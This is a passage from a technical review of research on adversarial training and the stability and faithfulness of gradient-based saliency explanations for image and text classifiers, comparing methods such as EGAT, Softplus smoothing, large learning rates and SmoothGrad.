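The comparison omits the most important baseline here, the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Some of the methods it includes performed very poorly. IG-NORM, for example, had lower adversarial accuracy than ordinary training on six of the eight datasets, with only 1.88% on LabelMe. These poor results may reflect the instability that Chen, Wu and colleagues had described in deep networks, since the ResNet-50 is much deeper than the networks in the original tests of IG-NORM.

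EGAT also performed better under most of the other attacks, including one that makes semantically coherent changes to an image. But under larger PGD attacks, its accuracy on the wildlife photographs fell to about 10–20%. The study did not include results for attacks with many more steps, so EGAT's accuracy might still collapse under them, as IG-NORM's did on MNIST.

The study measured the quality of the explanations with two scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring regions are removed, and a large drop suggests that those regions mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when only those regions remain, so a low value is better. The results are mixed:

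| Collection | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, EGAT | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.48 | 9.65 | 38.69 | 1.42 |
| LabelMe | 13.97 | 19.71 | 12.78 | 13.76 |
| SUN09 | 18.63 | 16.40 | 27.16 | 34.19 |
| Location 46 | 43.43 | 58.44 | 15.02 | 52.12 |
| Location 100 | 54.50 | 86.47 | 26.32 | 51.28 |

Compared with ordinary training, EGAT improved comprehensiveness in seven of the eight collections and worsened sufficiency in seven. At Location 46, removing the highlighted regions hurt EGAT's prediction more than the ordinary network's, but keeping only those regions preserved EGAT's prediction much less well. This may be because EGAT's networks need both the highlighted regions and much of what surrounds them.

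The study tested which parts of the loss matter by training versions without the guidance loss and versions without the whole adversarial loss. The table gives their adversarial accuracy on five of the collections.

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Location 46 | Location 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| EGAT without the adversarial loss | 11.3% | 7.4% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 26.6% |
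| EGAT without the guidance loss | 55.7% | 55.2% | 47.6% | 42.8% | 62.4% |
| Full EGAT | 55.7% | 52.2% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 55.3% |

The guidance loss did not make predictions more robust. Without it, adversarial accuracy averaged 58.1% across all eight datasets, compared with 56.5% for the full method. Nearly all the robustness came from the adversarial loss. Removing that loss cut average adversarial accuracy from 50.5% to 17.4% on the seven datasets other than Caltech101.

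However, the experiment doesn't show how much of EGAT's gain comes from consistent heatmaps. The adversarial loss penalizes changes in both the prediction and the heatmap, and every version of EGAT tested kept both penalties or dropped both. The prediction penalty could account for most or all of the gain. It is almost the same as the one in TRADES, which on its own gave the ConvNet of Chen, Huang and colleagues an adversarial accuracy of up to 34.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with zero for ordinary training. The heatmap penalty has a combined weight of only 0.1 in the total loss, though its influence also depends on how large the heatmap distances are. Setting that weight to zero and changing nothing else would isolate the heatmap penalty's contribution, but the study doesn't report this test.

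## Stable explanations without a consistency loss

An ordinary network's saliency map often looks like static, but an adversarially trained network's map tends to be clearer and may show the outline of the object. Researchers have looked for a reason, since adversarial training has no loss term for explanations. If robustness or smoothness from another source already keeps explanations stable, a consistency loss may be unnecessary.

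A clear map need not be a stable one, however. A heatmap could trace a dog's outline in one image and change completely in a neighbouring one. The best-known accounts of why robust networks have clearer maps mostly concern what the gradient looks like at a single input. (The next section examines a theorem that a robust model has robust explanations.)

### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define robustness at an image x as the distance ρ(x) to the nearest point where the label changes. For a two-class linear classifier with score w·x, this distance is

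ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|,

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. They call |w·x| / ‖w‖ the alignment of the image with its saliency map. Take the image (3, 4), which has length 5. If the gradient is (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away. If the gradient is (3, 4), the boundary is 5 away, the furthest possible, and the saliency map is a copy of the image.

The equality no longer holds if the score has a constant term. With the gradient (1, 0) and a constant of 2, the distance to the boundary is 5 but the alignment is still 3. Networks have many such constants, called biases. Etmann and colleagues estimate the distance by treating the network as linear around x. For ReLU networks with biases, they prove only that this estimate is at most the alignment plus a correction for the biases. Greater robustness therefore guarantees greater alignment only if the correction is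 small.

They tested the idea on networks trained with different strengths of gradient penalty, 16 on MNIST and seven on ImageNet. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single network, alignment and robustness were strongly correlated across MNIST images, but not visibly correlated across ImageNet images. So for large photographs, the theory may explain why one network has clearer maps than another on average, but not why some images get clearer maps than others.

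Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity. It ignores the sign of w·x, which was negative about as often as positive on ImageNet, so a map was about as likely to resemble the photograph's negative as the photograph itself. It also changes if the pixel values are shifted or rescaled, and Etmann and colleagues warn against equating it with interpretability. Alignment does not measure stability either. Each linear classifier in the example has the same gradient at every input, so their explanations are equally stable although one classifier is more robust.

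### The normal of a nearby boundary

The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues relates the saliency map to the decision boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the classifier's gradient points along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Moving along the normal is the shortest way to change the label. A ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an input x depends only on the linear region that contains x, so it may be normal to a boundary that the network would have if that region extended further, but doesn't actually have.

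The paper proves that a stable gradient avoids most of this problem. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance near x, and the nearest boundary point x′ is within that neighbourhood, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖,

where g(x) is the saliency map and n is the normal at x′. With λ = 2 and a boundary 0.1 away, the map and the normal differ by at most 0.2. The proof is short because n is simply the gradient at x′. (With more than two classes, the normal is the difference between two logits' gradients, so the result fits a two-class network with a single score best.)

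This result assumes that the explanation is stable, so it can't explain why a robust network would have stable explanations. Robust predictions even loosen the limit by moving the boundary further away. At a distance of 0.5, the map and the normal could differ by 1.0 unless λ also fell. Wang and colleagues also prove a result that includes a source of stability, but only for one-layer ReLU networks whose output is averaged over Gaussian noise. As the noise increases, the gradient at x gets closer to the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

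In their measurements of deep networks on CIFAR-10, the distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example was 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet it was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. These distances aren't corrected for scale, and robust networks usually have smaller gradients, which may explain some of the difference. A map's closeness to the normal also didn't consistently track how well it located the object, with correlations of 0.46, 0.40, 0.07 and −0.19 on four measures of localization.

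Using the nearest adversarial example as the baseline for Integrated Gradients also produced sharper maps that were more concentrated on the object, without retraining the network. This worked even for ordinary networks, so the noise in a map may come partly from the attribution method.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and photographs make up a tiny part of the whole space. Researchers often picture realistic images as lying on a curved surface, the data manifold. A small change in lighting moves an image along the manifold, while added static moves it off. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that robust networks have meaningful gradients because those gradients point along the manifold. (Srinivas and Lakkaraju also worked on the low-curvature networks described earlier.)

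They prove that, for very small random noise, the output changes much less when noise moves the input off the manifold than it does under noise in general if and only if little of the gradient points off the manifold. For example, suppose realistic inputs vary only in x₁ and the gradient is (3, 1). Noise with variance σ² in both x₁ and x₂ changes the score by an average squared amount of 10σ², of which σ² comes from x₂. The off-manifold share is one tenth, the same as x₂'s share of the gradient's squared length. The theorem doesn't show that robust networks have either property.

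In a second theorem, Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class, has gradients that involve only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They call these parts the signal. The theorem assumes that a mask can separate the signal from a remainder that is independent of the label. They acknowledge that some datasets have no such remainder. In a dataset that mixes wildlife with pictures of deep space, for instance, even the background helps predict the label.

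The link to real networks depends on two hypotheses, that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie within the signal, and that robust training produces such gradients. A plausible mechanism for the second is that a robustness penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to classify the data. In the example above, changing the gradient from (3, 1) to (3, 0) makes the network more robust without reducing accuracy, because x₂ never varies in the data.

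The experiments support these hypotheses. Networks trained with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial attacks were more robust off the manifold than on it. The larger this difference, the closer their gradients were to those of a generative image model, which served as the standard for gradients that look meaningful. But the theory does not cover how fast the gradient changes. A gradient could be (3, 0) at one image and (−3, 0) at the next while staying on the manifold.

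### Why sparse maps need not be stable

Adversarial training also makes saliency maps sparser, with more values close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the kind of attack used in training. As described earlier, shifting every input value slightly can change a linear score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training against this attack favours a small sum.

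Suppose a linear score has to reach 1 at the input (1, 0.5). The shortest weight vector that does this is (0.8, 0.4), with length 0.89, but its absolute values add up to 1.2. The weights (1, 0) are longer, with length 1, but their absolute values add up to only 1, so they are better against this attack. They also ignore the second input.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects a classifier that, among those with the lowest possible error, minimises the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries plus a measure of complexity. The proof uses a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain losses. In experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger budgets also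 made gradients sparser when the budget limited the change to each pixel. As the theory predicts, this did not happen when the budget limited the total length of the attack.

A sparse gradient can still jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under random input noise, but worsened their relative output stability, which is the relative change in the explanation divided by the change in the logits (lower is better). The table gives the results for plain gradients. Sparsity ranges from 0, where importance is spread evenly, to 1, where it is all in one pixel. Imagenette contains photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

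| Measure and dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

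The ratios may have worsened only because the explanations stabilized less than the outputs did. Adversarial training is designed to make outputs change less, which reduces the denominator. If the change in the explanation fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while the change in the logits fell from 2 to 1, the ratio would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

The last column shows results with a fixed Gaussian blur applied to the feature maps after the network's first block. The blur kept nearly all the sparsity and reversed about two thirds of the worsening on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on Imagenette, but had almost no effect on CIFAR-10.

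### Replacing ReLU with Softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues, who had traced attacks on heatmaps to sharp bends in the surface of inputs with the same score, also proposed a remedy. It removes the creases of a ReLU network by replacing each ReLU with

softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt)),

which rounds off the corner at zero. A small β gives a gentle bend, and a very large β is almost the same as ReLU. As Mehrpanah and colleagues restate the theorem, the surface's curvature is then at most βC, where C depends on the network's weights, as long as the gradient stays away from zero nearby. Halving β therefore halves the limit on how fast the explanation can change, if the weights stay the same.

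The earlier three-feature example can be written with a ReLU as

S(x) = 4x₂ + 4 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₃.

With x₂ at 0.99, lowering x₁ from 1.00 to 0.98 changes the gradient from (4, 0, 1) to (0, 4, 1). After replacing the ReLU with Softplus at β = 10, the same step changes it from (2.1, 1.9, 1) to (1.9, 2.1, 1). The squared difference between the two gradients falls from 32 to 0.08. Softplus does this by averaging the slopes on the two sides of the crease. Wang and colleagues note that in one-layer networks, replacing ReLU with Softplus is exactly equivalent to averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of random noise.

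The replacement also changes the score, here from 4.50 to 4.76 at the starting point. In a deep network, such changes can accumulate across layers and ruin the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper makes the replacement after training, while their follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trains the network with Softplus from the start. Another option is to keep the original network for predictions and use the smoothed copy only for heatmaps, but the heatmaps then come from a slightly different network than the one making the predictions.

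### Why a large learning rate might help

Mehrpanah and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that ordinary training can produce stable explanations if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is large enough. Their argument starts with how the loss changes with the weights.

Near a minimum with a single weight w, the loss is roughly ½cw², where c is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If c is 8 and η is 0.1, the factor is 0.2, and w quickly settles at the minimum. If η is 0.5, the factor is −3, so each step lands three times as far away on the other side of the minimum. Training can only settle where c is below 2/η, which is 20 for the smaller learning rate and 4 for the larger one. A large learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an earlier theorem that gives the same limit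 of 2/η for networks trained with a squared loss.

Flatness in the weights doesn't directly concern explanations, which depend on how the output changes with the input. But each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so the two kinds of sensitivity are related. For a network with output z and weights θ, earlier researchers proved that, averaged over the data,

k · ‖∂z/∂x‖² ≤ ‖∂z/∂θ‖²,

where k depends on the weights and on the size and sensitivity of each layer's activations. Consider z = a · w · x at x = 1. With a = w = 2, the squared input slope is 16, the squared sensitivity to the two weights is 8, and k is 0.5. With a = w = 1, they are 1, 2 and 2. The flatter network is also much less sensitive to its input.

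Mehrpanah and colleagues combine the two results under three assumptions:

- Training has almost converged and is stable.
- The loss is twice differentiable with respect to both the weights and the inputs.
- k does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They conclude that a larger learning rate lowers the loss's maximum curvature with respect to the input, on average over the randomness of training. The third assumption is essential, because if k fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, a weight sensitivity of 2 would allow a squared input slope of 20, more than the original 16. In a small network on MNIST, they found that k rose with the learning rate. The result doesn't cover adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

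The derivation has two limitations. First, it approximates input curvature with the formula used in Smooth Surface Regularization, which includes the logits' slopes but not the creases between linear regions. A large learning rate might also soften the creases, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this. Second, the proof compares upper limits on the curvatures, not the curvatures themselves. If the limit is 20 for the smaller learning rate and 4 for the larger one, the actual curvatures could be 2 and 4, so the larger learning rate would have the higher curvature. The proof relies on the gap between limit and curvature narrowing as the learning rate rises, but this isn't enough, because the gap also narrows in this example, from 18 to 0. The proposition is therefore best treated as a reason to expect the effect, and the main evidence is experimental.

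### The comparison on Imagenette

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. For each of 500 images, they searched for a small change that would turn the saliency map as far as possible from its original direction. They rescaled both maps to length 1, so that only their directions mattered, and took the distance between them as the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0 means the direction did not change, and 2 means it reversed.

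| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Explicit gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
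| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, so it also favours flat minima. The smooth activation is Softplus for the ResNet-50 and GELU for the ViT.

For the ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate matched the explicit penalty's stability and nearly matched its accuracy, without the fourfold increase in training computation mentioned earlier. Replacing the activation after training gave the most stable maps, but only when the ResNet-50's accuracy was at chance. Training with Softplus from the start gave maps as stable as those from the large learning rate, but accuracy was eight percentage points lower.

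The explicit penalty here is on the size of the gradient, as Ross and Doshi-Velez's was, rather than on the difference between two gradients. None of the methods used an explanation consistency loss, so the results don't show that a large learning rate could replace one.

The baseline may also have been unusually weak. The baseline ResNet-50 was trained with a learning rate of 0.005, compared with 0.5 in the large setting, and was six percentage points less accurate. All the other methods used 0.005 too, because several of them failed to train at higher rates. The comparison therefore shows that a very small learning rate can lead to fragile explanations, but it doesn't show how much a penalty would help a network trained with a well-chosen learning rate.

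Adversarial training had a further disadvantage with the ResNet-50, because its training attacks could change an image by only 0.0001, while the attack on the explanation could change it by up to 1 in the same units. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller ResNet-18 and training attacks of up to 0.001, adversarial training reached a sensitivity of 0.18, better than the large learning rate at 0.24 and the baseline at 0.35. The explicit penalty made explanations less stable than the baseline, with a sensitivity of 0.57. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the dataset and the settings.

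The large learning rate also made other attributions harder to attack on the Imagenette ResNet-50. Sensitivity fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM. With random noise instead of an attack, sensitivity fell from 0.23 to 0.15 for the plain gradient but rose from 0.01 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM. The statistical tests compare images, not training runs, so they don't measure how much these figures would vary if the networks were retrained.

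### Why attention maps behave differently

The ViT's attention weights, which can also serve as an explanation, did not become more stable in the same way. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one. Their argument is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in a layer's attention weights shrinks as the lowest entropy the layer can reach rises. For example, with two patches, weights of (0.6, 0.4) have an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. The largest change possible without lowering the entropy is swapping them to (0.4, 0.6), which has length 0.28. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) are more concentrated, with an entropy of 0.33, and swapping them is a larger change, of length 1.13. The proof limits how far attention could move, but doesn't establish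 how large a change to the image would be needed to move it that far.

A large learning rate tends to lower attention entropy. In softmax attention, the inner products of the patches' query and key vectors determine the attention weights. Earlier work found that the lowest reachable entropy falls roughly exponentially as the matrices that produce these vectors grow, and a larger learning rate makes them grow. A larger learning rate can therefore make attention less stable even though it steadies the gradient.

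To test whether softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with unnormalised attention, which applies GELU to the queries and keys and uses their inner products directly, without making the weights sum to one. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette. Rollout and flow both trace attention back through the layers to the image.

| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, large learning rate | Unnormalised, baseline | Unnormalised, large learning rate |
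|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made no map more stable and made three much less stable. With unnormalised attention, it made three maps more stable, left one unchanged and made one less stable. This supports the idea that normalisation blocks the benefit, but removing normalisation didn't produce the most stable maps. With unnormalised attention, the last layer's sensitivity was still 0.33 after the improvement, compared with 0.14 for the softmax baseline.

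However, the softmax baseline was stable because it weighted the patches almost equally, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27. Such a map can hardly change, but it also does little to distinguish one patch from another. Raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the weights, would stabilise attention with the same drawback.

Removing the normalisation helped only with GELU. With ReLU, Softplus and two other functions, less even attention was still more sensitive, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the reason open. They call removing the normalisation necessary for the benefit, but on CIFAR-10 a large learning rate also reduced sensitivity in a softmax network, which keeps the normalisation. The sensitivity of its last layer fell from 0.91 to 0.00, and that of the average over layers from 0.59 to 0.34. The baseline's reported entropy was within 0.0001 of the maximum,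 so the weights should have had almost no room to change. Either entropy doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results, or the reported entropies and sensitivities come from different weights.

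## Whether more stable explanations are more faithful

A high stability score alone is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The nearly uniform attention maps on Imagenette were very stable, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation gets the best possible max-sensitivity score.

A steady map of a changing gradient must be wrong somewhere, and the triangle inequality shows by how much. Let g₁ and g₂ be the input gradients at two neighbouring inputs, and let e₁ and e₂ be the maps that some method gives there. If faithfulness means closeness to the gradient, at least one map is wrong by

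½(‖g₁ − g₂‖ − ‖e₁ − e₂‖)

or more. The gradients (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), on either side of the crease in the earlier three-feature example, are 5.66 apart. The single map (2, 2, 1) is perfectly stable but wrong by 2.83 at both inputs. The maps (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) change half as much as the gradients do, and each is wrong by 1.41. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (*Transparent Trade-offs*, 2024) argues that the right balance depends on the task.

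### Tests of faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness add or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes.

- Insertion starts from a blank image and adds regions in order of their attribution, highest first. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. If the probability goes 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 as four regions appear, the score is 0.725. If the decisive region comes last and the sequence is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, the score is 0.275.
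- Deletion starts from the full image and removes the regions in the same order. A faithful ranking should make the probability fall quickly, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the scores reported earlier for Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training, measure the drop in probability after removing the top features or everything else.
- Infidelity tests the size of the attribution scores as well as their order.

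Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average, over random changes I to the input, of

[I · e − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where e is the attribution and f is the network's output. The attribution predicts how much the output will fall when I is subtracted, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction. The choice of changes decides which explanation counts as faithful. For vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is the best possible explanation. For a single large change from the input to a baseline, any attribution whose predicted change is exactly right is optimal, which is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

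Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They built images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then used explanations to guess which half a network relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimises infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (described below) and Integrated Gradients. Each figure comes from 32 answers, so the results for the last three methods are indistinguishable from guessing. The explanation that minimises infidelity had an advantage, because infidelity was defined here by removing one half of the image or the other.

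All these tests, in their usual forms, give the network unnatural inputs. A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. One remedy is to train a new network on the masked images, but the test then measures how useful the remaining pixels are to the new network.

The problem is worse when researchers compare two training methods. A network trained to handle inputs with missing parts can score better on insertion or sufficiency even if its attributions are no more faithful. Researchers can detect this by scoring a random ranking of the features on both networks, since no training method makes a random ranking faithful.

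### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the resulting saliency maps. For S(x) = max(4x₁, 4x₂) + x₃ at (1.00, 0.99, 0.50), the plain gradient is (4, 0, 1). With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives about (2, 2, 1), and the map hardly changes if x₁ drops to 0.98.

Whether the smoothed map is less faithful depends on the size of the changes it has to predict. The table gives the infidelity of both maps when either x₁ or x₂ moves up or down by a fixed amount, with all four changes equally likely.

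| Size of change | Gradient (4, 0, 1) | Smoothed map (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.000016 |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.289 | 0.145 |

A change of 0.002 does not reach the crease, so the gradient predicts its effect exactly. Raising x₂ by 0.2 increases the score by 0.76, but the gradient predicts no change. The smoothed map predicts an increase of 0.40, which is closer but still too low.

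Yeh and colleagues used large changes in their experiments. On MNIST, SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, with the attributions multiplied by the input, it cut sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. They conclude that the right amount of smoothing can improve both properties.

Their theorem gives conditions for this. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

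C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original maps nearby. C₁ is small if the output's response to the changes varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's predictions do. C₂ is small if neighbouring maps err in opposite directions, so that their errors cancel in the average. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5 the factor is 0.83, and smoothing helps. The bound is meaningful only if C₁ is below ¼, since the denominator is otherwise zero or negative.

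Yeh and colleagues also show that if an explanation changes much more than the network's output, it must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. For the earlier score 0.01 sin(1000x), the gradient at 0 predicts that a step of 0.1 will change the output by 1, at least a hundred times the real change. An unstable map can therefore describe the network poorly away from the exact input, even when it is the true gradient.

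*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports similarly mixed results. Its method, MeTFA, uses sampling and a statistical test to smooth explanations. Smoothing slightly lowered some attribution methods' scores on standard faithfulness tests but significantly raised scores on versions of those tests designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations may overfit to features that matter only at the exact input. However, the paper introduced the robust tests itself, and they suit a method that averages over noise.

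### Smoothing the network

Averaging a network's gradients over noise gives the same result as averaging its scores over the noise and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad's map is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. It is only approximately faithful to the original network, which makes the predictions.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call such a stand-in a surrogate and define an "explanation gap" to measure how much it distorts the explanation. They attribute the graininess of plain gradients to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels, a reliance that a smoothed heatmap hides. They propose reducing the sharp transitions in the network itself instead, so that its plain gradient is already smoother.

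*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, likewise states that robust models are guaranteed to produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones.

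Tan and Tian prove that if a model isn't robust, composing it with a kernel (averaging it over nearby inputs) makes its explanations strictly more robust. But an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and their experiments cover six explanation methods and four network designs. Their result is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' because smoothing can help or hurt, depending on its strength and on the changes used in the test. The table above shows both outcomes.

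The theorem requires a stronger kind of robustness than labels or outputs that resist change. The score 0.01 sin(1000x), for example, never varies by more than 0.02, but its slope ranges from −10 to 10. In experiments, Chen, Huang and colleagues also found that robust predictions and stable explanations were largely decoupled, and Kamath and colleagues found that the advantage of adversarially trained networks disappeared on larger datasets.

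Explanation consistency training changes the network rather than the attribution method, so it avoids the explanation gap. Suppose training replaces the creased score with 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. The gradient is then (2, 2, 1), as SmoothGrad gave for the old score, but now it predicts exactly how the score responds to input changes of any size. Even so, a gradient that predicts changes accurately may not highlight the features that decided a particular prediction.

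### Whether gradients find the informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank every image's pixels by the size of the input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
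3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the bottom pixels from the accuracy on the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Ordinary networks scored above zero on SVHN but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST at most values of k. Ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

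Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training raised them further. This is good evidence that robust training makes gradients better at finding informative pixels. It isn't conclusive, because the mask comes from a network that has already classified the image, and the mask's shape may give the new network information about the label.

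Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the informative pixels are known. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

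This seems to happen because the digit can appear in either place. When Shah and colleagues always put it at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places that matter in other images. They also prove that it can occur in very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, each example has a signal in one of several blocks, and they construct a classifier whose gradient is equally large in all the blocks, including the empty ones.

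The simplest version has ten inputs. In each example, one of the first five inputs equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five inputs classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five inputs and 0 for the rest, whichever input is nonzero. This gradient accurately describes how the output would change if any input changed, but it doesn't show which input decided the prediction.

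The sum is linear, so its explanation consistency loss is zero, and the loss therefore does not penalize leakage. Adversarial training stopped the leakage in the same type of network, and the gradients then highlighted the input that contained the signal. Shah and colleagues do not establish how. The gradients that passed the test were less constant than those that failed, because they have to change when the signal moves to a different input.

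### Robust training for text classifiers

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) looked for a similar effect in language. Its method, REGEX, fine-tunes the language model BERT with two additions. The first makes the model more robust by penalizing the input gradient and using the virtual adversarial training described earlier. The second, explanation-guided training, masks the words with the lowest Integrated Gradients scores and trains the model's attention to match the scores on both the full and the masked text. Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

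The table shows the results on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. Li and colleagues rescale sufficiency so that higher is better for both tests. Scaled attention multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, and DeepLift compares each unit's activation with a reference value.

| Training | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
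|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Explanation-guided training only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robustness training only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| REGEX (both) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Robustness training accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, explanation-guided training did little or nothing to improve sufficiency and lowered comprehensiveness, although it helped a little when combined with robustness training. Neither part penalises the model when a small change to the text changes the explanation, so the gains came without an explanation consistency loss.

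Li and colleagues also scored random rankings, which provides a check for the problem with unnatural inputs. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, the sufficiency of gradient times input rose from 0.18 to 0.59, but that of a random ranking rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Nearly all the apparent gain must therefore come from the model's greater tolerance of missing words. On SST, the random score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, so tolerance of missing words can't explain the gains there.

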